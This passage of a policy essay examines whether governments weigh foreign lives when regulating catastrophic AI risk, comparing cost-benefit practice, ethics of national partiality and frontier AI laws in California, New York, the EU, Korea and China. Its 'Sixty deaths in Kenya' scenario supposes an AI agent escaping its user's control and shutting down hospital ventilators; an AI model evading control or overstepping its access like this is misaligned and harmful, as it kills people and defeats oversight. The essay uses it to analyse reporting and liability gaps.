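A government may also doubt that restraint will help if a rival carries on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two self-interested states that can either race towards superintelligence, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. If losing control would do enough harm compared with the benefit of winning, both states pause without any concern for foreigners. If the harm is low, both race. In between, each may be willing to pause only if the other does, or the leader may pause while the trailing state keeps racing. A government that counted foreign deaths would judge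 the same catastrophe to be worse, which could lead it to pause instead of race.

### Governments do not reliably follow cost-benefit analysis

The United States has required agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major regulations for more than 40 years. But *Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson, 2025) reports that several of these requirements "are often ignored", and that some analyses of major rules contain no quantitative estimate of benefits. Spending programmes, which make up most of Shulman and Thornley's package, attract less attention. When the government revised its guidance in 2023, it received 4,492 public comments on the draft for regulation and 50 on the draft for spending.

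In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency went further and said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing some air pollution. The agency argued that its old method conveyed more certainty than the evidence justified and said it would consider alternatives, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). The legal scholar Caroline Cecot replies in The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* that leaving out the largest benefits predictably makes protective rules look less worthwhile. Most of the people these rules protect are American, so undercounting foreigners cannot explain the change.

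Shulman and Thornley give several reasons why a government might neglect catastrophes that threaten its own voters. People find it hard to grasp the size and likelihood of such events. Anyone who campaigns for prevention bears much of the burden and receives a tiny part of the benefit, and politicians gain little from a cause that few voters know about. These problems would exist even if the catastrophes threatened no one abroad.

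### How much foreign lives can explain

If a safety measure is worth its cost to a country's own citizens, neglect of foreigners cannot explain why the government fails to fund it. How much of the total shortfall that neglect does explain depends on how quickly the returns to spending diminish. If each doubling of the budget cuts risk by the same amount, the best budget is proportional to the total value of the lives counted. The best budget for the world is then 3.9 times the best budget for the United States alone if lives are valued by income, and 24 times if they are valued equally.

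Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year, and their package would raise it to as much as $1 billion. The table starts from $100 million and shows how much of the missing risk reduction comes from ignoring foreigners:

| Most that American lives alone justify | Share due to ignoring foreigners, by income | The same, by lives |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion a year | 37% | 58% |
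| $10 billion a year | 23% | 41% |

The rest of the shortfall comes from failing to protect Americans. These shares are only illustrative, and on Jones's corrected baseline, ignoring foreigners would account for the whole shortfall. But if the first few billion dollars achieve as much as Shulman and Thornley believe, the self-interest objection holds for the cheapest measures, and much of the present inaction has domestic causes.

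When safety is expensive, the decision depends on whether foreign lives count. Suppose a delay in AI development costs Americans $3 trillion and everyone else another $3 trillion. If the US government counts only Americans, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers their risk of death by at least 1 in 1,600. If it counts everyone, a reduction of 1 in 3,200 is enough when lives are valued by income, and 1 in 19,000 is enough when every life is valued as much as an American's. A self-interested government would therefore fund cheap safety research but reject many delays that would benefit the world.

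Counting foreign lives can also decide whether prevention is worth funding when a government expects most of its own citizens to survive. Shulman and Thornley assume that Americans would be as likely to die as anyone else, so each would have a 56% chance of dying in a catastrophe that killed 5 billion of 9 billion people. If better medicine and food reserves cut that chance below about 34%, the $400 billion package would cost more than it was worth to Americans on the conservative figures. At 10%, it would be worth only $116 billion to them. A government that counted only its own citizens might then find it cheaper to stockpile vaccines for them than to prevent the catastrophe, which would leave people elsewhere unprotected.

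## Whether a government may count foreign lives for less

A government that ignores foreign deaths may approve a far riskier AI project than one that counts every life equally. Its defenders call this loyalty, and their argument has three steps:

1. A government is its citizens' agent.
2. An agent may favour the people it acts for.
3. So a government may give foreign lives less weight than its citizens' lives.

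The first premise fits the usual picture of democracy, in which citizens choose the government and pay for it. The second fits how people think about lawyers and doctors. A lawyer who cared as much about the other side's interests as the client's would be doing the job badly.

Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves open how large the discount may be. Domestic-only counting gives foreign lives a weight of zero, which is the most extreme discount possible. The table returns to the project worth $10,000 to each American and nothing to anyone else, and shows the highest risk of a worldwide catastrophe that the US government should accept at different weights:

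| Weight of a foreign life, relative to an American one | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,500 |
| 10% | 1 in 3,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 28,000 |

There are about 23 foreigners for every American. A government that discounted foreign lives by 90% would still give foreign deaths, taken together, more than twice the weight of American ones.

### A rescue and a dam

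A government makes two decisions. In the first, an earthquake strikes a distant country, and a $2 billion relief operation would save 1,000 people. The government spends the money on its own citizens instead. In the second, a company wants to build a dam near the border. The dam would be worth $2 billion to the government's citizens, but it would have a 1% chance of bursting and drowning 100,000 people in the country downstream. The government approves the dam.

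Each decision leaves the citizens $2 billion better off, and on average 1,000 more foreigners die. At the American value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, 1,000 deaths count as a loss of $14.2 billion, so the government would decide the other way if the people dying were its own citizens. It would choose the $2 billion only if it valued a foreigner's life at less than about a seventh of a citizen's. The numbers are the same in both cases, yet many people who would forgive the first decision would condemn the second.

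This is partly because a government acts as its citizens' agent, and they cannot give it a permission they do not have. A citizen may spend money on family rather than on earthquake victims, so a government may put its own citizens first when it spends their money. But no citizen may gamble with strangers' lives for profit, and citizens do not gain that right by acting together. So the second premise is plausible when applied to helping foreigners but much less plausible when applied to harming them.

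The best-known defenders of national partiality accept that it does not permit harming foreigners. Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, argues that nations are valuable communities partly because their members owe each other special duties. A state may therefore put its own people first when it provides resources. But Miller holds that the duty not to harm is strictly impartial, and that a state may not violate foreigners' basic rights even to secure large benefits for its citizens.

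Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, argues that states sometimes owe foreigners more care than they owe their own citizens. Goodin uses long-settled principles of international law as a rough guide to shared moral beliefs. Under these principles, a state may let a factory's fumes damage its own citizens' property, or harm them by diverting a river, but it may not do the same to people across the border. American law at the time capped the liability of nuclear plant operators at $560 million. If a reactor in Detroit had contaminated Canada, Goodin writes, the cap would not have limited what Canadians could recover under international law. States made these rules partly for their own protection, so the rules are imperfect evidence about morality, but they do count against the assumption that compatriots come first in every kind of decision.

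### Where duties to compatriots come from

One explanation for this pattern is that a country works like a mutual-benefit society. Members accept burdens, such as taxes, conscription and some pollution, in return for benefits. Foreigners get none of the benefits, so the society may not make them bear the burdens. Goodin thinks this model describes ordinary beliefs fairly well, but he rejects it as a justification because it would exclude citizens with severe disabilities who will always receive more than they contribute, and would require full membership for foreign workers who contribute a great deal.

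Goodin argues instead that duties to compatriots are part of the duties owed to everyone, divided up so that somebody carries them out. Hospital patients do better with one assigned doctor each than with a small share of every doctor's time, and borders assign each person a government in the same way. If a clerical error leaves a patient without a doctor, every doctor in the hospital shares responsibility for that patient. Likewise, if someone's own government cannot protect them, the responsibility passes to all other governments.

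Frontier AI fits that exception because Kenya's government, which is responsible for protecting Kenyans, has no authority over a developer in California. Goodin assigns the residual duty to states as a group, which might let each one wait for the others. But in his example of a drowning swimmer whom only one person can save, the general duty to rescue falls on that person. A developer's home state is often in this position, because nobody else can order the developer to stop.

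Cosmopolitans, who hold that nationality has no basic moral importance, object to putting compatriots first. Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick setting out the common view that people owe more to their countrymen than to others, and perhaps more to their own race. Racial preference once felt as natural as national preference, so that feeling cannot justify favoring compatriots. Miller answers that special duties arise only in groups that are valuable and not founded on injustice, which can include nations but rules out racial hierarchies. This disagreement matters little for decisions about dangerous AI, because the partiality Miller defends does not extend to imposing harm on foreigners either.

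### Is permitting a developer the same as imposing harm?

Miller classes protecting foreigners from third parties as a positive duty, like aid, and allows a state to favour its own members in carrying out such duties. A home state could use this to defend counting foreign lives for less when it regulates frontier AI. It could say that the developer is the third party, because a private company creates the danger and the government only fails to prevent it.

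But a developer's home state does more than stand by. It enforces the developer's contracts, taxes its staff and may buy its products. Above all, it stops anyone else from intervening. If Canadian police crossed the border to shut down a data centre in Oregon, the United States would treat it as an attack. A bystander who locks everyone else out of a swimming pool takes on the lifeguard's job, and a government that reserves for itself the power to stop a developer takes on a similar responsibility.

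This reasoning also affects who should pay for safety research. If Switzerland pays for research that makes American models safer, its spending is aid to the rest of the world, and the Swiss government may reasonably limit it. If the United States pays for the same research, it is more like the dam's owner paying for inspections. So partiality can excuse a small safety budget more easily in a country with no frontier developers than in a country that has them. It can also excuse the United States from some spending on dangers that come entirely from Chinese models.

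### What a home state might reply

One reply is that every policy exports some risk. Airliners crash in foreign cities, and cargo ships carry diseases. A state forbidden to impose any risk on foreigners would have to ground its planes and keep its ships in port. This is a good argument against an absolute ban. It also raises a difficulty for anyone who treats the duty not to harm as strict, because it is unclear whether a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone violates that person's rights. But it doesn't support ignoring foreigners, because a government that weighed every life equally would still allow the flights, which bring large benefits at a tiny risk. In the table above, such a government would even accept a 1 in 30,000 chance of a worldwide catastrophe.

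A second reply is that risks are mutual. Neighbouring countries endanger each other with their power stations, trucks and livestock, and nobody tallies the risks precisely. This seems fair when the risks are roughly equal. But most countries have no frontier AI developer and expose Americans to no comparable risk. The benefits of AI could still compensate them fairly, but Fan and Nguyen estimate that low-income countries have gained very little so far.

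Governments might also say that they cannot ask 8.2 billion people for consent. They do not ask each of their own citizens either, but citizens can vote a government out and share in the tax revenue, and people abroad can do neither. As substitutes, a home state could consult their governments, promise compensation or count their deaths in its analysis. Compensation would be worthless after an extinction, so that leaves consultation and counting, which both have to happen before the decision.

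### Letting citizens set the price

In *Valuing Foreign Lives*, Rowell and Wexler (2014) examined how American officials already trade domestic resources against foreign lives in regulation, injury lawsuits and the law of war. Rowell later explained that they had thought it quite possible that officials had developed workable principles of their own. They instead recommended a compromise, a default rule that the government should spend what its own people are willing to pay to protect foreign lives.

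The amount Americans would pay to protect foreign lives is probably well above zero. Dana (2009), in *Valuing Foreign Lives and Civilizations in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, ran online surveys and concluded that US residents value foreign lives substantially. Being generous in a survey costs respondents nothing, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But an analysis that leaves foreigners out assumes Americans would pay nothing to protect them, and Dana's results make that assumption hard to defend.

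Rowell and Wexler's rule works well for the earthquake, where the question is how much of their own money citizens want to give, but badly for the dam. The domestic VSL reflects what people would pay for their own safety, whereas under this rule the people who profit from the dam would decide what the lives below it are worth. If they stopped caring about the country downstream, the dam would become acceptable under the rule even though it was no safer.

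### Four reversals on the cost of carbon

The United States has repeatedly had to decide whether to count foreign losses in the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. An agency multiplies this figure by the tonnes a rule would prevent and adds the result to the rule's benefits. Much of the damage falls abroad, so excluding foreign losses makes the figure far smaller.

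The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues the general instructions for such analyses. The main set is *OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"* (Bolten, 2003). Under it, agencies were to focus on domestic effects and discount future effects at 3% and 7% a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). Discounting matters a great deal here because much of the damage lies decades ahead, and a higher rate makes it look smaller.

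The Obama administration departed from the domestic focus in 2010, when a group of agencies published a global figure. Later administrations changed course three more times:

| Source of the estimate | Whose damage | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Obama working group, for emissions in 2030 | Global | $50 at a 2.5% discount rate (2007 prices) |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under Trump, in a 2019 power plant rule | Domestic | $1 at 7%, $8 at 3% (2016 prices) |
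| Biden working group, for emissions in 2030 | Global | $89 at 2.5% (2020 prices) |
| EPA under Biden in 2023, for emissions in 2030 | Global | $140 at 2.5%, $380 at 1.5% (2020 prices) |
| Trump administration guidance since May 2025 | Domestic, where the law requires any analysis | None |

These figures differ partly because of whose losses count, but also for other reasons. The discount rate alone accounts for the difference between $1 and $8, and better models and data help to explain the rise from $89 to $140. Multiplying a global figure by the American share of the benefits roughly isolates the effect of scope. Conversable Economist's *Should U.S. Government Cost-Benefit Analysis Look Outside the U.S.?* (2014) gives this share as 7–10%, or 23% if benefits are proportional to GDP. At those shares, a global figure of $50 becomes a domestic one of $3.50 to $5, or $11.50. A rule that cut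 emissions at a cost of $30 a tonne would pass on the global figure and fail on any of the domestic ones. The Congressional Research Service found that the first Trump administration's low estimates contributed to several decisions to repeal or revise earlier rules.

In November 2023 OMB completed a revision of Circular A-4 that recommended global estimates for greenhouse gases and a 2% discount rate for long-term effects. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, by one of the economists who reviewed the draft, reports that most of the reviewers thought the change of scope ill-advised. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes 2026), by another reviewer, supports a revision, with caveats. Robinson recounts that the new administration rescinded the revision in January 2025 and returned to the 2003 text.

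The administration then went beyond domestic-only counting. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025), then the acting head of OMB's regulatory office, told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it and to look only at domestic effects unless the law demands more. Clark also told them not to put a dollar value on the damage, arguing that the uncertainties are too great, and said the occasions for doing so would be "few to none". American policy therefore now generally assigns no dollar value to climate damage, whether in the United States or abroad.

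By late 2026 the administration was also repealing the rules themselves. In February the EPA withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, the legal basis for its vehicle standards. In September it rescinded greenhouse gas limits on power plants (Law360, *EPA Repeals Power Plant Greenhouse Gas Rule*), and in October the administration announced it was ending limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production (Zycher 2026, *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*). The EPA expects the vehicle repeal to save Americans money, but Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that it will cost them more than $700 billion over about 25 years. If that estimate is right, the standards were worth keeping even if only the effects on Americans count.

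The United States has changed its policy on counting foreign climate damage four times in 15 years, each time without a new law. If an AI rule relied on similar guidance, regulators could stop counting harm to foreigners after any election.

### The case for counting only domestic benefits

Gayer and Viscusi (2016), in *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits*, defend the older practice. They point out that American agencies normally counted benefits to US citizens until the 2010 change, and they ask whether the people whose benefits count should be the people who pay for the policy. They also argue that the Clean Air Act allows some consideration of foreign interests, but only for countries that offer the United States the same treatment. The Regulatory Review's *The Case Against Using Global Benefits to Set U.S. Climate Policy* (2014) summarises this legal argument.

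Legal Planet's *Whose Benefits Count?* (2014) replies, drawing on the legal scholars Eric Posner and Jonathan Masur, that choosing whom to count is a policy decision, not a matter of economic method. That seems right, so economics alone cannot justify either a domestic or a global scope. Gayer and Viscusi's point about who pays is stronger for aid than for harm. It treats lower emissions as a service that Americans buy and foreigners enjoy for free. But the emissions are American too, so one could equally say that foreigners have been suffering damage they did not cause. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Climate Change Cosmopolitanism* that a country should count the harm it does to others.

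A government can count the harm its own country causes abroad without accepting an equal duty to relieve every hardship there. This distinction answers the practical worry that global counting has no obvious limit. On that view, if American agencies must weigh every foreign life equally, perhaps they should also move most of the health budget to poor countries, where the same money saves more people.

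### Counting foreigners in the hope that they reciprocate

Howard and Schwartz (2019), in *Think Global*, argue that counting climate damage worldwide serves American self-interest. Suppose two countries can each prevent a tonne of emissions for $30, and each tonne does $25 of damage in each country. Acting alone, either country would pay $30 to save itself $25, so neither acts. If both act, each pays $30 and avoids $50 of damage. A country that counts damage worldwide may encourage others to do the same, and it then gains from their cuts.

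How much encouragement would it take? Let *D* be the global damage from a tonne, *s* the American share of it, and *r* the number of extra tonnes that other countries cut for each tonne the United States cuts. An American cut is then worth this much to Americans:

*s* × *D* × (1 + *r*)

The domestic figure, adjusted for reciprocity, equals the full global figure only when *r* = 1/*s* − 1, where *s* is the American share of the damage and *r* is the number of tonnes other countries cut for each tonne America cuts. If Americans suffer 10% of the damage, other countries would have to cut nine tonnes for each American tonne. At 7% they would have to cut 13, and at 23% a little over three. Weaker reciprocity supports a figure between the domestic and global ones. For example, if other countries cut one tonne for each American tonne, the domestic figure would double.

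Sceptics doubt that reciprocity is anywhere near complete, and Climate Impact Lab's *Calculating the Climate Reciprocity Ratio for the US* has tried to measure it. Kotchen's *Which Social Cost of Carbon?* finds that, in theory, every country prefers a social cost of carbon above its own domestic damage, but countries would find it hard to agree on a common figure. Self-interest can therefore be a strong argument against counting only domestic harm, but it is a weaker argument for counting everyone in full.

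The arithmetic looks less favorable for frontier AI. Americans are 4.2% of the people at risk, so other countries would have to remove 23 units of risk for every unit the United States removed before self-interest justified counting everyone equally. If losses are counted by income, the American share is 25.5% and the requirement falls to about three units. But only China has a frontier industry of comparable size. If China matched American risk reductions one for one, each American reduction would be worth twice as much to Americans. It would still be worth 12 times as much to the world as to Americans if losses are counted by lives, or about twice as much if they are counted by income.

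In a bargain between two governments, each can monitor the other more easily than it could monitor nearly 200 countries, and neither can hope that someone else will do the work. But a bargain in which the United States and China fully counted each other's people would cover only about 21% of humanity.

Other countries could offer something besides safer AI. Taiwan makes the chips, the European Union controls access to a large market, and Singapore and Qatar supply capital. Each could ask the home state to count its people's safety in return. A poor country with none of these has little to trade, so under the reciprocity argument it is like a member of Goodin's mutual-benefit society who cannot contribute. A home state that relied on reciprocity alone could ignore a country such as Chad, but it would still have a duty not to endanger people for profit.

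## Whose harms frontier AI laws count

American agencies left out foreign climate damage because they were following White House guidance. A frontier AI law could leave foreigners out in other ways, by defining harm narrowly, directing the regulator to protect only residents, exempting models that residents never use, or requiring developers to report accidents only to domestic authorities.

Five sets of binding rules can be compared on these four points. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed an amended version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services date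 from 2023.

| Law | Harm that counts | Whose interests the text names | What it covers | Whom the developer must tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The public | Training, internal use and release | State emergency office |
| New York | The same | The public | The same, if at least partly in New York | Office in the state's financial regulator |
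| EU | Risks with a significant impact on the Union market | People in the Union | Models on the Union market | European Commission's AI Office |
| South Korea | Risks from very large models, with no set death toll | The Korean people | Conduct that affects Korea's market or users | Science ministry |
| China | Mainly illegal content and threats to security | The Chinese state, public and citizens | Services for the public in China | Chinese authorities |

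### Definitions that ignore nationality

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

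- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the death toll and these three acts as separate ways to meet the definition, but the statute requires both the harm and one of the acts.

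The definition does not limit where the victims live. An incident that killed 30 people in Kenya and 25 in Uganda would qualify, with a total of 55 deaths. New York's definition, in the text published by the New York State Senate, is the same in every important respect. On this point, the two states give foreign and local lives equal weight, unlike American climate policy.

The property threshold is less neutral. Suppose a model hacks a dam and the flood destroys houses worth $500,000 each. The damage reaches $1 billion after 2,000 houses. If the houses are worth $10,000 each, it takes 100,000. A disaster in a poor country that destroys a lot of property but kills few people can therefore fall below the threshold, even if a much smaller disaster in California would meet it.

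Both states also exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the US military lawfully used a model in an operation that killed 60 people abroad, those deaths would not count. The exclusion doesn't mention nationality, but US military operations kill far more people abroad than at home. The EU's act similarly exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

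### Europe's definition and its code

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines systemic risk, the EU's key term, as a risk specific to the most advanced general-purpose models that has "a significant impact on the Union market", either because the models reach many users or because they could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely through products built on a model.

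The wording allows two readings. Under the narrow reading, harm abroad counts only if it also affects the European market. Under the broad reading, a model that matters to the European market can pose a systemic risk through harm anywhere, because the list of negative effects has no geographical limit. The narrow reading fits the rest of the act better. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", and Article 1, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), describes the act's purpose as protection against harmful effects "in the Union".

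Both readings give the same result for most of the worst risks. A model that can help somebody make a pandemic virus endangers Europeans wherever the first victims live. The readings would differ on a flaw in payment software that only East African banks use, which could ruin millions of people without affecting the European market.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, partly closes this gap. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the act, although Meta refused to. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code's descriptions of these risks don't require the victims to be in Europe. For any other risk, signatories consider whether it would have a significant impact on the Union market. So a signatory that assesses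 cyberattacks properly should find the payment flaw, but the code doesn't require it to give Kenyan losses the same weight as French ones when it decides how much risk to accept.

### What the regulators are for

SB 53 opens with findings about AI's benefits "for Californians and the California economy". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats the passage with New Yorkers in place of Californians and keeps the reference to wildfire forecasting. Both states' findings about danger refer to the public and public safety without naming a place. Findings like these have little legal force, so they support only limited conclusions.

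More importantly, neither state asks its regulator to weigh lives against anything. A large developer must write a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish it and follow it. But *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards and calls the approach "very light-touch". California's regulator cannot refuse a model for being too dangerous, so it never makes a decision in which it could discount foreign deaths. The developer makes that decision, and has less reason than a government to count harm to other people, at home or abroad.

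According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Someone would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, and for whom. The final version drops the prohibition and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

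Under Article 93, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale in Europe, or have the model withdrawn. To order safety measures, it needs serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level. The Commission would have a weak legal basis for acting on a danger confined to Africa, however many people were at risk.

South Korea's and China's rules refer more explicitly to their own people. The Korean act aims to protect the rights and dignity of the people (*gukmin*, the usual word for a country's nationals), improve their quality of life and strengthen national competitiveness. China's measures aim to protect national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations. China has also published an AI Safety Governance Framework that discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but this guidance does not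 bind developers.

### Rules for producers and rules for consumers

The EU, South Korea and China focus on regulating AI used by their own residents, including imported AI, and pay less attention to what their companies sell abroad. The EU's AI Act covers an American company that offers a model in Europe. But its rules for general-purpose models would not cover a French company that trained one in Paris and sold it only in Kenya, because those rules apply when a developer first makes a model available on the EU market.

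South Korea's act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. China's measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer could therefore serve only foreigners without being subject to them, though other Chinese laws would still apply.

This approach also leaves a gap for models that are never released. The EU act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before then. A developer can therefore avoid the act's duties for its most capable model by keeping it off the European market, even if the model escapes from a data centre and does damage in Europe.

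Once a developer plans to sell a model in Europe, however, the code expects it to manage risks throughout the model's life, including during development. And recital 97, in the act's preamble, exempts a developer's own model only if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that used an unreleased model to run a service sold in Europe might not qualify for this exemption, but one that used it only to design the next model would have a good argument that it did.

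California's SB 53 applies to producers, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's development, storage and use as well as its release. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This is probably the most valuable part of the law for people in other countries, because a model that escaped before release could reach them as easily as it could reach Californians. New York's law also covers internal use, but only for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so it would not cover a model that a company trained and kept in Texas.

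Every developer above the computing threshold must report serious incidents, but in both states the fines for failing to report apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller company with a dangerous model would therefore face no fine under these laws if it failed to report an incident.

### Whom a developer must tell

California gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Neither law limits the choice to American agencies, so the developer could tell a foreign police force, but telling only the FBI would apparently also be enough.

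California's officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the list does not include foreign governments. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which seems broad enough to include foreign governments. Neither state requires anyone to warn a country in danger. Both keep the reports out of public records and will publish only an annual summary without company names.

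A reasonable explanation for California's narrower list is that foreign relations are a federal responsibility, so a state would normally leave it to the federal government to warn another country. But SB 53 does not require the state to tell the federal government either, and the act could not oblige that government to pass a warning on. Agreements between governments could fill this gap, as later conventions on nuclear accidents were meant to do.

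SB 53 doesn't require developers to give the state some early warnings. The Assembly committee's analysis explains that lawmakers narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to cases that cause actual harm. If a criminal group steals a model's weights, the developer has to report the theft under this law only once it results in death or bodily injury. A country that the thieves planned to attack would benefit most from learning of the theft before anyone is hurt.

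In Europe, the developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A single death is enough, and the definition does not require the person to be in the EU, but all the reports go to European authorities. Signatories to the code must make an initial report within ten days of learning that their model was involved in a death. California also requires reports of some incidents that kill only one person, such as a loss of control, but the European definition covers any death that an AI system causes.

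### Sixty deaths in Kenya

Suppose a company trains a model in California and sells access to it worldwide. An AI agent built on the model escapes its user's control, breaks into the network of a Kenyan hospital group and shuts down the ventilators. Sixty patients die, and nobody in the United States is hurt.

The incident easily meets California's definition because the agent carried out a cyberattack with no human oversight, it evaded control, and more than 50 people died. The company would have to report it even if only one patient had died, because loss of control that causes a death is reportable by itself. If New Yorkers use the model and the RAISE Act is in force, the company must notify New York within 72 hours. If the model is on sale in Europe, the company must also notify the AI Office. The European Commission could also treat the attack as evidence of a risk at Union level, since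 an agent that can shut down ventilators in Nairobi can probably do the same in Marseille.

Kenya's government has no right to any of these reports. It will know that 60 people are dead, but perhaps not which model caused the deaths, whether other copies of the agent are running or how to stop those copies. The company may know all of this. If it believed the immediate danger had passed, these state laws would let it wait two weeks before telling an office in California.

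The company pays no fine for the deaths themselves, but it can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it failed to report the incident, misled the public or broke its own safety plan. The deaths are a loss of $852 million at the American value of a statistical life, $14.2 million. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The state's voters elect the attorney general, whose lawyers have many other responsibilities.

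The families could still sue under ordinary negligence law, which SB 53 leaves in place, but it would be difficult to get an American court to hear the case. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), which arose from a plane crash in Scotland, the US Supreme Court held that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less deference than an American's. A judge could dismiss the case in favor of the Kenyan courts, where the families might win a judgment against a company with no assets in Kenya.

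If the same 60 people had died in San Diego, the company's duties under SB 53 would be the same. But the state would already be managing the emergency, the attorney general would face strong pressure to investigate, and the families could sue in their local court. Almost all the difference comes from how officials and courts choose to use the law rather than from how it defines harm.

### Three bills in Congress

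*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that would create a regulator inside the US Commerce Department with the power to block a model. Such a regulator would have to decide how much danger is too much. None of the bills was law on 4 December 2026.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. When its sponsors introduced an earlier version in July, Representative Jay Obernolte promised it would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and keep the United States the global leader in AI, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That version focused on the largest developers and most advanced models, and would have required independent audits, risk assessments and incident reports.

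Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. A release licence would protect foreigners from models that are dangerous for everyone. It would do less to prevent harm from models that developers were still using internally or, if it covered only the American market, from models released only abroad.

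The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal as well as external use. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could limit how fast a developer's models improve. The secretary's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

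The act's sponsors describe its beneficiaries differently. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs refers to "Americans' safety", while Representative Don Beyer promises a safer future "for the country and the world". Politicians write press releases for their voters, so neither phrase is good evidence of how an official would apply the act. The announcement promises incident reporting but does not mention a duty to warn other governments.

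With these powers, the choice between counting only Americans and counting everyone would matter far more than it does under SB 53. For a project that benefited only Americans, a commerce secretary who counted only American lives would accept 24 times as much risk of a worldwide catastrophe as one who counted everyone equally. If the department set its safety standards by regulation, the 2003 version of Circular A-4 would steer its analysis towards domestic effects unless the act directed otherwise. The circular probably wouldn't cover decisions about individual models, so those would depend even more on the secretary's judgment.

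The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Kenyan patients are third parties in the ordinary sense of the term, so their families could have a stronger claim under the bill than under negligence law. This provision fits an agent that acts on its own better than a model that follows a terrorist's instructions. The families would still need an American court to hear the case, and the bill would help them most if it expressly gave foreign victims the right to sue.

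Even then, the developer might pay much less for deaths in Kenya than for deaths in San Diego, because American courts base damages for a death partly on what the victim would have earned. If a court awarded only 30 years of lost earnings, the developer would owe $3.6 million for 60 victims who each earned $2,000 a year and $108 million for 60 who each earned $60,000.

### Do neutral definitions already protect foreigners?

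A defender of SB 53 could reply that this argument focuses too much on what happens after a disaster. The law's main purpose is to make developers more careful beforehand, and that care is hard to limit to people of one nationality. A developer usually trains a single model, and if it teaches that model to refuse to design a virus, the model refuses whether the target is Mombasa or Sacramento. Developers also publish their safety plans, which officials in Nairobi can read. On this view, a definition that ignores nationality already gives foreigners nearly everything that Californians get.

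This is largely right for risks that threaten everyone, but much less convincing where a developer can protect some places better than others. A company might test its safeguards thoroughly in English and barely in Swahili. SB 53 requires it to publish the languages a model supports, but not how well the safeguards work in each one. The company might also warn American hospitals about a security flaw weeks before African ones. Neither choice would clearly break the law if the company had followed its own published plan.

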